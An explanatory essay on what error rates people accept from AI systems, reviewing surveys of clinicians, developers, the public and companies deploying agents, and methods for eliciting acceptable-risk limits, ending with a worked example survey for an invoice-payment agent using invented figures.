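The radiology department at a hospital in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use an AI algorithm that looks for osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, in knee X-rays. The algorithm was to sort patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist would read every image later. On its first day, it misclassified the first patient. The team was surprised by its own scepticism and began to ask how often the algorithm should be allowed to be wrong.

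In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe a poll of staff at a morning meeting in February 2022. They asked how often it was acceptable for radiologists and radiographers to make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, then asked the same question about AI models. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted errors in 11.3% of cases from colleagues but only 6.8% from AI.

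In an earlier validation study, the algorithm made errors in 13% of cases and people made them in 10% to 14%. The staff therefore accepted roughly their colleagues' existing error rate, but wanted the algorithm to make about half as many errors as it did. In these studies, an error was a disagreement with an expert, and the experts sometimes disagreed with one another.

The poll is weak evidence for either number. Secretaries and administrators answered alongside radiologists, and the researchers did not record who gave which answer. Everyone answered the question about people first, so that answer may have served as a reference point for the one about AI. Neither question included the consequences of a mistake for the patient. The answers about AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points around an average of 6.8%.

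The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. The group is so small that including this person would raise the averages to 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

Other surveys ask doctors to compare AI with specialists. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reports answers given in 2019 by 632 eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. For screening, 64% wanted AI to perform better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis.

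This is the opposite of what the effect of review would suggest, since a specialist can catch some of the errors in AI advice. The respondents may have reasoned that specialists gain little from advice no better than their own opinion, whereas a screening program can help people who would otherwise go unexamined.

Between 19% and 31% of each group wanted a diagnostic aid to beat even the best specialist. Eye doctors were the least demanding group and also the most likely to use AI every day. Familiarity may make people more tolerant, but the survey can't show this because the groups also do different work. Response rates were only 5% for the radiologists' college, 13% for the skin doctors' and 20% for the eye doctors', so the survey may not represent the professions well.

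Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, used a more detailed scale to ask German surgeons what level of error they would accept from AI. The possible answers ranged from the level of a doctor with less than five years' experience to better than that of a doctor with more than 15. Of the 148 surgeons who answered, 45% wanted AI for screening to be at least as good as the most experienced doctors, and 64% wanted the same of AI for treatment decisions. For screening, 30% would accept AI that was only as good as a doctor with less than ten years' experience.

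A survey answer such as "as accurate as the average specialist" becomes an error limit only if someone has measured how often specialists are wrong. Its advantage is that respondents don't have to judge whether 0.1% is realistic, though they may still overestimate the average specialist's accuracy.

The available surveys outside medicine are even less useful for setting an error rate. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked members of an online panel in September 2024 how important accurate results from AI tools were at work and in their personal lives. Of the 170 people who answered for both, 24% called accuracy extremely important at work and 9% in their personal lives. Including those who called it very important, the figures were 67% and 33%.

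People evidently expect more of AI at work, but a respondent who calls accuracy "very important" might accept one error in 20 or only one in 20,000. The survey did not define accuracy, and Besanson and Todeschini note that some respondents may have taken it to mean no errors and others an acceptable number of small ones.

There seems to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks lawyers or accountants what error rate they would tolerate from AI. Recent surveys in these professions ask about related matters:

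- Avalara, a tax software company, surveyed more than 1,500 senior finance leaders. Half of them felt significant pressure to show that AI agents were paying off, as Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI* reports.
- In a survey for the software company Maximor AI, 97% of respondents called human oversight critical for accurate accounting with AI, according to CFO Dive.
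- Among in-house lawyers, 45% considered the final approval of contracts off-limits for AI, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*.

It is less certain whether anyone has asked practitioners in software or customer service for such a rate. Choudhuri and colleagues did not ask for one in their study of Microsoft developers.

### Whether AI should face a stricter limit than people

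A stricter limit for AI can leave patients worse off. Suppose radiographers get 12% of knee X-rays wrong and an algorithm gets 10% wrong. A department that requires the algorithm to have an error rate of 6.8% or lower will reject it and keep the radiographers, and 20 more patients in every thousand will receive a wrong result than if it had used the algorithm. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the stricter limit is hard to justify to those patients.

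Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that the staff's attitude had more to do with feelings than with risk. People forgive colleagues they know and like, especially when the work is new, but they don't feel the same goodwill toward an algorithm. Some staff may also fear for their jobs. Women in Sweden gave a similar explanation in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. They were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw making mistakes as human, while most of them expected healthcare technology not to make any.

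Experiments on how people treat advice from computers have had mixed results. Besanson and Todeschini cite one by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make small errors abandoned it for worse human forecasters. They also cite Logg and colleagues, who found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

The preference for people may also fade when respondents have to weigh several things at once. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked patients with an eye disease to rank ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate, and whether anyone checked the result, mattered far more than whether a person or an AI made the decision. Whether the checker was human mattered almost as little. Some of these patients wrote in their comments that hospitals should not use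 AI at all, so a direct question about AI may exaggerate how much people mind it.

One sensible reason to be stricter with AI is that hospitals have long experience of how radiologists go wrong, but much less of how a new algorithm will behave on their own patients. An algorithm that gets 14 of 200 test X-rays wrong has a measured error rate of 7%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as about 11%. A department that accepts errors in 11.3% of cases from anyone, human or machine, could therefore reasonably require about 7% in a test of that size. This justifies a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the department tests the algorithm on more cases, but not a permanently lower limit for AI.

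A stronger reason is that an AI system can repeat the same error across many cases. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, while a fault in an AI system could affect every hospital that uses it. A second opinion from the same system is also worth less than one from a second radiologist. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 1%. An algorithm that always gives the same answer for the same image will miss the same 10% however many times it is run. In practice, a second radiologist still helps, but by less than this example suggests, because radiologists tend to struggle with the same difficult images.

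A lower average error rate is a poor remedy for this problem, because an algorithm can be right 99% of the time and still fail on every image from a new type of scanner. The hospital would do better to set a separate limit on how many patients one fault can affect before someone notices. It could then hold the algorithm and the radiologists to the same limit for ordinary, scattered mistakes.

Doctors also worry about liability for machine errors, which ranked second among the concerns in the survey by Scheetz and colleagues. The German surgeons saw legal responsibility as the main obstacle to using AI widely. A doctor who may be held legally responsible for an algorithm's mistakes has good reason to want a very low error rate, even if patients would be safer with the algorithm.

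But this reason concerns the doctor's interests more than the patient's. Flaws describes a survey in which many New Zealand emergency doctors considered a possible malpractice claim as important as what happened to the patient, while patients gave the doctor's position little weight. If the hospital or the manufacturer took responsibility for the algorithm's errors, doctors would have less reason to demand a stricter limit, even though the errors would harm patients just as much.

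## Surveys that ask how much practitioners would let AI do alone

Most surveys about AI at work ask what people would let it do without approval, not how often they would let it be wrong. The answers don't show what error rate a person would accept, although people who tolerate few errors should be slower to give up review. Three doctors might all refuse to let an AI system prescribe alone, for different reasons. The first may accept one error in 1,000 but expect the system to make one in 100. The second may accept only one in 10,000 and expect one in 2,000. The third may expect no errors at all but want to see every request in order to keep track of patients.

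### Prescribing without sign-off

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers whether they would support AI agents prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, as a pilot in Utah allows for some renewals. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% when the patient had no complex medical problems and 14% when the patient did.

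Concern about harmful errors could explain some of this pattern, since a wrong refill of a low-risk drug seldom does much damage. But it doesn't easily explain why so few people supported new prescriptions of these drugs. A refill repeats a choice a clinician has already made, while a new prescription requires diagnosing the patient and choosing a drug. Respondents may expect AI to make more mistakes with those decisions, or they may think a clinician should make them, but neither view implies a stricter error limit.

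The survey question closest to an error limit was about escalation, in which the agent stops and passes a case to a clinician if its confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without escalation. The survey offered no answer for people who opposed AI prescribing even with escalation, so some of the 67.4% probably held that view.

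An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated agent is 98% confident in its prescriptions, 98% of them are correct. If it acts alone only when its confidence is at least 98%, no more than about 2% of the prescriptions it issues alone will be wrong. Choosing the confidence threshold therefore sets an error limit for the outputs released without review. LaRocco and colleagues asked respondents who should choose this threshold, but not what threshold they would choose themselves. Only 5.3% named the AI company.

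A single threshold might not satisfy respondents. They considered two cases in which an agent was unsure, one where several drugs were defensible and one where the agent's training data contained few similar patients. About 60% said the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches. For the unusual patient, 47% wanted the agent to show only the clinical data, without suggesting any drugs, compared with 15% for the other case. Confidence scores are also least dependable for patients unlike those in the training data, so a hospital may need a separate rule for such patients.

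Some respondents' written reasons for refusing would still apply if the error rate were lower. One respondent pointed out that clinicians who no longer receive refill requests can't track when patients are due for a follow-up. Another worried that drug or AI companies would influence the agent's recommendations. The most common concern was that clinicians would take the blame for the agent's mistakes, and one respondent said they would never want to use AI on those terms.

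Most respondents worked for a single university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think their results are probably somewhat too negative. Inexperience with AI is unlikely to explain the opposition, since 86% of respondents already used it at work.

### What predicts how much developers allow

The Microsoft study by Choudhuri and colleagues gives more evidence about why people refuse. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, which left 448 developers after they excluded incomplete, careless and uninformative responses. The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models placed each of 1,535 answers on the five-level autonomy scale by majority vote. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models.

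In 10% of these answers, developers would let AI act subject to a veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. They would give AI the most freedom in testing, code review and security, and the least in mentoring, communication and learning, where the typical answer was to let it only make suggestions.

The developers also rated each task, for example on how important it was and how accountable they felt for it. The table shows how these ratings and two personal traits relate to the odds of giving AI more autonomy. A value of 0.82 means the odds were 18% lower for a developer whose rating was one standard deviation higher.

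| Rating or trait | Letting AI produce the work | Letting AI decide without required approval |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the task | No clear link | No clear link |
| Accountability for the result | 0.82 | No clear link |
| Identifying with the task and enjoying it | No clear link | 0.78 |
| Mental effort the task demands | No clear link | 1.20 |
| Experience with AI | No clear link | 1.29 |
| Tolerance for risk | No clear link | 1.46 |

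The importance of a task had no clear effect on how much control developers kept, which suggests they weren't thinking mainly about the harm a mistake could do, although importance is only a rough measure of that harm. Tolerance for risk is closer to tolerance for errors, and it had the largest effect in the table. But it is a general attitude, which a company can't convert into an acceptable number of faulty software changes per thousand.

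The other links have less to do with how many errors are acceptable. One developer did not want AI to write all the code "because I enjoy coding". Another said that approving a change "puts my name on it". Developers with demanding tasks were more willing to let AI decide, and one who loved coding would still hand it over because there was too much work. This is partly consistent with the break-even formula, which allows a higher error rate when a check costs more. More experienced AI users may also have let AI do more because they expected fewer errors, or knew better which errors to expect.

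All these factors and the type of task together explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding lasting differences between individual developers, which the survey did not explain, raised the total to 49%. Developers may differ in how much error they would tolerate, but also in how good they expect AI to be in three years.

The results are correlational and come from one company with a strongly pro-AI culture. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that this culture makes the refusals more informative, since developers elsewhere might allow even less.

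### Preferences among the general public

A survey of the public found a similar mixture of motives. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) showed each of 289 US adults nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 and asked how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of the answers and none of it in 16%. For communication tasks such as translation and scheduling appointments, 25% wanted AI to do everything. For mental health and emotional support, 10% wanted it to do everything and 32% wanted it to do nothing.

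People wanted AI to do more when they trusted it more, expected to save money, or had used it for the same task before. They wanted it to do somewhat less when they feared life would become less fulfilling. How much a task affected their own well-being, or that of people they cared about, made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. It may still have mattered indirectly, because people may trust AI less with tasks that affect them more.

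In the main analysis, trust had by far the strongest link to how much respondents would let AI do alone, which makes their answers even harder to read as error limits. Trust in an AI agent is largely an expectation that it will do the task well, so someone whose trust grows may hand over more work without becoming more tolerant of mistakes.

People who wanted AI to do little or nothing could choose from eight reasons, including the seriousness of a mistake, a wish for more human judgement or oversight, privacy, the personal nature of the task, and enjoyment of it. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how often people chose each reason, so the study can't show what share of refusals came from concern about errors. The tasks were hypothetical, and most of the participants knew AI well and used it often.

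### The limits that teams put on agents

How organisations use agents may be better evidence than what people say they would allow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Every question was optional, so some results rest on only about 30 answers. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and events about agents, which may have attracted unusually capable teams.

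Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for at most four. A step limit works as an error limit only if the team knows how often a single step fails. Teams had other reasons to keep runs short, such as getting results faster. They may allow longer runs now that models have improved.

Many of the interviewed teams limited the harm an error could do rather than how often errors happened. Six let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in computer systems and writes a report. An engineer then decides what to do. A wrong report wastes the engineer's time but can't bring down a live service, so the team can tolerate far more errors than if the agent made repairs itself. Three other teams let agents make changes only in a separate test environment.

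Of the 31 systems for which respondents answered the question, 74% had people check whether outputs were correct, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. Some teams learn about errors slowly. For example, nobody may notice a mistake by an agent that handles insurance claims until the company loses money or a patient's approval is late. In at least two teams, a second model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. A team could use the random sample to estimate the error rate among answers that nobody would otherwise check, but it would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

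Pan and colleagues' questionnaire had 47 questions. One asked for the longest delay the team would allow before a result, but none asked for the highest error rate it would accept.

### Companies that drop human approval

The technology news site VentureBeat repeatedly surveyed companies in 2026 about letting agents change production systems, the live systems that customers and staff use. Its report *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covered 157 companies in June. Two-thirds already let such changes go live based on automated tests alone, or were working towards it. But only one in 20 fully trusted those tests, and half had released an agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer.

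Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share of enterprises allowing or planning to allow agents to make changes without review was 75% in July and 56% in August. The 56% excludes companies that do not use autonomous agents. It includes 32% that already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that planned to within a year. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

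Companies probably did not change their minds this quickly. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members, who chose whether to take part. The August group of 140 included more people who make the final decision on buying AI. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%, but the two surveys reached different buyers. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the August group contained different kinds of companies.

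The surveys also give little sign that companies withdraw permission after a failure. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that in July, the companies most likely to remove people from the process were those whose agents had passed a test and then failed a customer. The more likely explanation is that companies that use agents heavily have more chances to see one fail and also save more by ending review, though these companies may have decided that such failures were tolerable. By August, 61% of companies that tested agents before release had seen at least one such failure in the past year, but a company with one failure in a million tasks counts the same in that figure as a company with one in a hundred.

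### Why permission cannot be converted into an error rate

When 5% of prescribers support an AI system working alone, the other 95% cannot all object because it makes more errors than they would accept, and nobody knows how many do. If a new version of an agent made no mistakes, the doctor who expected one error in 100 would let it prescribe, but the developer who enjoys coding would still want to code, and the clinician who uses refill requests to keep track of patients would still want to see them. A doctor worried about blame might agree to the new version, but might also have agreed to the old one if someone else had accepted liability.

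A yes is slightly more informative than a refusal. A developer who believes that an agent gets 1% of changes wrong and still lets it work alone accepts an error rate of at least 1% for that work. But none of these surveys asked respondents what error rate they expected, so a yes does not set a lower bound on the rate they would accept. Even if the surveys had asked, a refusal would be ambiguous, because the respondent might have refused for a reason unrelated to errors.

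Someone could reply that permission matters, not doctors' views on error rates, because a hospital has to decide whether to switch the agent on. Doctors who object may keep checking every prescription, and the hospital would then save nothing. People can also legitimately refuse because they want to enjoy their work or avoid blame for a machine's mistakes. If developers do not want AI to mentor new colleagues, their company has little use for an error limit on mentoring.

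This reply is right about which tasks an organisation should consider handing over, but it does not help with choosing an agent for them or deciding when to switch one off. Suppose a hospital's doctors agree to automatic refills of low-risk drugs. One agent gets one refill in 100 wrong, and a more expensive one gets one in 10,000 wrong. The doctors' permission covers both, although they might have refused if they had known the first agent's error rate.

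Companies that use automated tests to approve changes face the same problem. Each test needs a pass mark, and an agent that reaches it goes live. If the company has not chosen an error limit, whoever sets the pass mark in effect chooses one.

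## Ways of asking that give more dependable answers

To answer the question "What error rate would you accept?", people have to weigh several kinds of error, picture very small numbers and guess what they would get in return. Researchers have developed easier methods, most of which involve showing people specific results and working out a limit from their reactions.

### Rating concrete scenarios

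Kay, Patel and Kientz, in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), designed a survey about products that recognise events, such as a monitor that detects which household appliance is running. Respondents imagine using their clothes dryer 10 times in three months. The monitor correctly reports 8 of these uses and mistakes the other 2 for a different appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when another appliance was running. Respondents rate how likely they would be to find this accuracy acceptable, to find the monitor useful and to start using it. They rate 16 scenarios in all, with different numbers of each kind of error.

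The scenarios use counts because earlier research suggested that people reason better with counts than with percentages. They vary recall, the share of real events that the system catches, separately from precision, the share of its reports that are right. A statistical model then estimates how much each matters to people. For the 50 respondents, the formula most likely to match their ratings was

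score = precision^w × recall^(1 − w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when people mind false alarms more.

This weight depended on what the product did with its results. For a burglar alarm that texts the owner, w was about 0.36, and for one that calls the police, it was 0.53. Suppose one alarm catches every intruder but half of its alerts are false, while another never gives a false alert but misses half the intruders. If the alarms send texts, the formula gives the first a score of 0.78 and the second 0.64. If they call the police, the scores are 0.69 and 0.72, so people would slightly prefer the alarm that misses intruders. The estimate of w for the police alarm is uncertain enough that people may weigh the two errors equally.

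Kay and colleagues also tested whether people's answers about imaginary systems predict their opinions of real ones. They asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts they already used and some hypothetical forecasts. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, barely better than the average error of 1.09 points from always guessing the typical rating. People also found real forecasts more acceptable than hypothetical ones with the same accuracy. A survey about an agent that nobody has used may therefore produce a limit that is too strict.

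To get a limit from these ratings, a company still has to decide what share of respondents must find a result acceptable. It would also need to change the scenarios for most office work, because their precision and recall range from 50% to 100% and an error affects at least one event in ten. A company can learn little about how people would react to 2 mistakes in 10,000 from how they react to 2 in 10.

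### Raising the risk until people refuse

When people rate errors, they can call every one unacceptable without giving anything up. Trade-off methods require them to give up one thing to get another. In the threshold technique, a respondent chooses between the present situation and an alternative that offers a fixed benefit but carries some risk. The researcher raises the risk if the respondent accepts the alternative and lowers it if they refuse. The respondent's limit lies between the highest risk they accept and the lowest they refuse. Hauber and Coulter (2019) reviewed 43 studies that used this technique, and over half of them estimated the highest risk that patients would accept for a benefit.

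*Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) used the technique with 982 members of the British public. Respondents imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A treatment would cut this chance by 40 percentage points, but it carried a 5% risk of mild side effects, a 2% risk of serious infection and a 0.02% risk of serious side effects. After the first choice, the survey changed one risk at a time, up to twice. People who accepted the highest risk on offer then stated their own maximum.

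The same people also took part in a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once. Each person made 15 choices between two treatments and no treatment. The treatments differed in their effectiveness, their three risks, and how and how often patients took them. A statistical model estimates how strongly each feature affects people's choices, and the highest acceptable risk follows from the ratio:

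highest acceptable risk = size of the benefit × (effect of one point of benefit ÷ effect of one point of risk)

If one percentage point of extra infection risk puts people off ten times as much as one point of protection attracts them, they would accept up to 4 points of extra risk for 40 points of protection.

The two methods gave similar limits for serious infections and serious side effects, but for mild side effects the limit from the choice experiment was 32.7 percentage points higher. The choices included rates of mild side effects only up to 10%, so the higher limit depends on extending a trend to more than three times any rate that respondents considered. Such a survey should include rates high enough that most people would refuse them.

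Two methods can also give similar averages but very different results for the same person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, asked 249 people about devices for treating narrowed arteries. Respondents could accept a higher risk of dying within five years in return for a lower chance of needing another procedure. The two methods gave similar average limits, but for 48% of respondents the results differed by more than 2 percentage points. A department that interviews only a few people should therefore not rely heavily on any one person's figure.

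Limits for several kinds of error can also be too loose when taken together. In *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) point out that the usual calculation finds the limit for each risk assuming the other risks stay fixed, but patients must accept all the risks of a treatment at once. In return for faster service, someone might accept 100 late payments or one lost payment, but not both.

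Choice experiments about AI are now fairly common in medicine. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most to respondents in 17 of these uses. But a ranking by importance doesn't set an error limit, and it depends on the options in the survey. Accuracy will seem more important if it varies between 70% and 99% than if it varies between 95% and 96%. Only five of the studies asked patients, who suffer the consequences of medical errors, while 16 asked the general public.

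Different ways of asking can give opposite answers. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares a survey about skin care with a British citizens' jury. In the survey, the ability to explain a diagnosis counted for more than accuracy. The jury had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, and between 86% and 92% of its members preferred accuracy for healthcare. The studies involved different people and different medical decisions, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

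### Working out how bad each error is

Metric elicitation estimates how much people mind different errors by asking them to compare two systems at a time. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues proposed it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) for programs that sort cases into two classes. For example, a program might estimate the chance that a tumour is cancerous and raise an alarm if the chance is above a cut-off. A low cut-off misses few cancers but causes many false alarms.

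Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people aged 25 to 28. It works as follows:

1. The computer calculates what would happen to 100 patients under different cut-offs.
2. The respondent sees the results of two cut-offs side by side and picks the better one.
3. After four such comparisons, the computer discards half of the range of possible cut-offs and repeats the process with the rest.
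4. When the range is narrow enough, its midpoint gives the weights. A cut-off of 12.5% has odds of 1 to 7, so it implies that missing a cancer is 7 times as bad as a false alarm, as in decision curve analysis.

Six of the ten people treated a missed cancer as 6 or 7 times as bad as a false alarm, but the answers ranged from 1.8 to 31 times. Ali and colleagues then showed each person 15 more randomly chosen pairs. For nine of the ten people, the weights predicted at least 87% of the choices. When the researchers asked directly how much worse one error was than the other, nobody could answer with full confidence. The results are encouraging, but the study didn't compare this method with a simpler one, and some of the random pairs may have been easy to predict.

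The method becomes less precise when one error is much worse than another. The search stopped when the range was about 3 percentage points wide. For someone with a cut-off of 12.5%, the true ratio is between about 6 and 8. For the two people with the highest ratio, 31, it could be anywhere from 20 to 63. A payment to a fraudster may be hundreds of times as bad as a late payment, so an accounts department would need a much finer search.

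The weights also only show which of two agents a person would prefer, and both may be too unreliable to work alone. To find a limit, the department has to include its current arrangement in the comparisons, with the clerks' errors and the cost of their work.

### Combining the views of experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer a question separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. This usually continues for two or three rounds. Junior staff can disagree with their managers anonymously, and the exchange of reasons can clear up misunderstandings. In the chest-pain surveys, for example, doctors may have had different totals in mind, and a second round could have revealed this. But some people give way just because they are in the minority, so agreement at the end doesn't prove that the experts persuaded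 one another.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert for whom only 10 do is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts whose ranges contain the true value about as often as they should, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

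An accounts department could use Cooke's method to estimate how many wrong payments its clerks catch or how much stolen money it could recover. The break-even calculation uses both numbers, and the department may have poor records of them. One of the test questions might be how many letters about new bank details turned out to be fraudulent last year.

Cooke's method is much less suitable for choosing the error limit. It scores people's knowledge of facts, but a limit also depends on how much a supplier's lost payment matters compared with a cheaper service, and that question has no correct answer to score against. Getting every test question right does not entitle a fraud investigator to more say on it than a supplier. The department could use the method to estimate the facts, share the estimates with everyone, and then ask for limits without weighting people by their test scores. Sharing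 the estimates also deals with the objection that suppliers know too little about fraud to give a sensible answer.

### How framing and recent mistakes change the answers

People who have just seen a program make a mistake may judge it more strictly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants predicted how successful business students would be or how US states ranked by number of air passengers. Most first saw how accurate a statistical model, a person, or both were. They then chose whether the model or the person would make the forecasts that determined their bonus.

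The model was better in every study, with people's errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's when the task concerned students and nearly twice as large when it concerned air passengers. Participants who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it. In most of the studies, this was clearly true even of those who had seen it outperform the person. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person. The Copenhagen radiology staff answered their poll after an algorithm had misclassified its first patient, so a similar effect may have lowered the error rate they would accept from AI.

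Later experiments have complicated this finding. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked 87 people to forecast river levels using advice they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The advice was bad in the first round and good in the next nine. The bad advice did not make people rely less on the algorithm than on the expert, and reliance on the algorithm then grew faster than reliance on the expert. The study was small and could have missed a moderate effect.

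The difference may also come from how researchers measure trust. Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved their forecasts towards the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose between a person and a model. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, found that when people had to choose, feedback had the same effect with forecasts of trends over time as it had with other forecasts in earlier studies. A department deciding whether an agent should replace its clerks faces this kind of choice, so Dietvorst's result is probably more relevant.

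Harvey and De Baets also found that showing people how accurate the human and algorithmic forecasts were could remove the effect of feedback. This is a good reason to give respondents the measured error rates of both the agent and the clerks before asking for a limit.

The examples in a survey should resemble the errors that the agent makes in practice, because people react more strongly to obvious mistakes. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which an obvious mistake put people off an algorithm more than an equally large mistake that was harder to spot. Obvious mistakes put them off other people in much the same way. If a survey's only example is an agent that pays $50,000 instead of $500, respondents may ask for a stricter limit than if the example is an agent that accepts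 a convincing forged letter, even if the forgery costs more.

People also judge a mistake less harshly when it comes from whoever normally does the work. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college whose admissions officer or algorithm had failed to identify 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. On a six-point scale of severity and concern, 594 participants gave these average ratings:

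| Usual way of choosing students | Mistake by a person | Mistake by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers | 4.23 | 5.01 |
| Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 |

People judged the algorithm more harshly, but the gap shrank from 0.78 points to 0.31 when algorithms were the usual method. People may therefore accept more errors from AI agents as they become common, even if each error does as much harm. A company that relies on an old survey could set a stricter limit than people now want, but answers to a new survey might partly reflect what people have got used to.

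Many people also have little feel for the difference between very small probabilities, such as one in 100,000 and one in a million, and may react to the words "one theft" without considering the total number of payments. Veldwijk and colleagues therefore showed such risks as both percentages and counts, and offered diagrams to explain them. A department can test for this problem by asking half of its respondents how many thefts they would accept in 10,000 payments and the other half how many they would accept in 120,000. If both groups give the same number, they are ignoring the total, and the survey has not measured a rate.

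### A survey for the invoice agent

Suppose the accounts department is deciding whether to replace its clerks with its agent. The clerks send 20 of their 10,000 payments a month to the wrong account. Under the break-even formula, the agent could send 45 to the wrong account because it saves money, and the department wants to know whether the people affected would accept that many.

The department asks five suppliers, five clerks and five managers. The suppliers bear much of the loss when a payment goes astray. The clerks know how errors happen but have jobs to protect. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to choose the model over another person than over themselves, and suggested that people may resist algorithms more when their own work is at stake. The managers are accountable for the losses but benefit from the savings. The department keeps the three groups' answers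 separate because of these interests.

Suppliers gain nothing from the department's savings, so the survey includes a different benefit for them, such as payment after 20 days instead of 30. If the department isn't willing to offer suppliers any benefit, it would do better to ask what compensation they would want for each error.

Next, the department defines its severity classes:

- A late payment reaches the right account more than a week after it is due.
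- A misdirected payment goes to the wrong account, but the department gets the money back.
- A lost payment goes to the wrong account and the department never recovers it.

For misdirected payments, each respondent chooses between the clerks, who misdirect 20 payments in 10,000, and the agent, which pays ten days sooner but misdirects some other number. Respondents see up to eight numbers for the agent, from 2 to 100, and are told to assume that late and lost payments stay at their present levels. Half of the respondents start at 2 and go up, and the rest start at 100 and go down, because the first number people see tends to influence their answers. The survey asks about late payments in the same way. For lost payments, which are much rarer, it gives the number lost over ten years, during which the department pays 1.2 million invoices.

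The table shows invented answers for misdirected payments.

| Misdirected payments in 10,000 | Suppliers who accept | Clerks who accept | Managers who accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One supplier and two clerks refuse an agent that misdirects 10 payments, although the clerks misdirect 20 and pay more slowly. These three must object to something besides the number of errors. The department asks them why, then repeats the original question with an outside bookkeeping firm in place of the agent. A clerk who also refuses the firm may be worried about losing work. A supplier who would accept 20 errors from the firm but only 5 from the agent may fear a software fault that misdirects hundreds of payments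 at once. A cap on the agent's daily payments could address that concern.

The average of the highest number each person accepts is 28, and the median is 20. A manager who relied on the average might set the limit at 30, which four of the five suppliers refuse. No supplier accepts the break-even figure of 45. The department should therefore report the whole table and whether people who started at 2 gave lower answers than those who started at 100.

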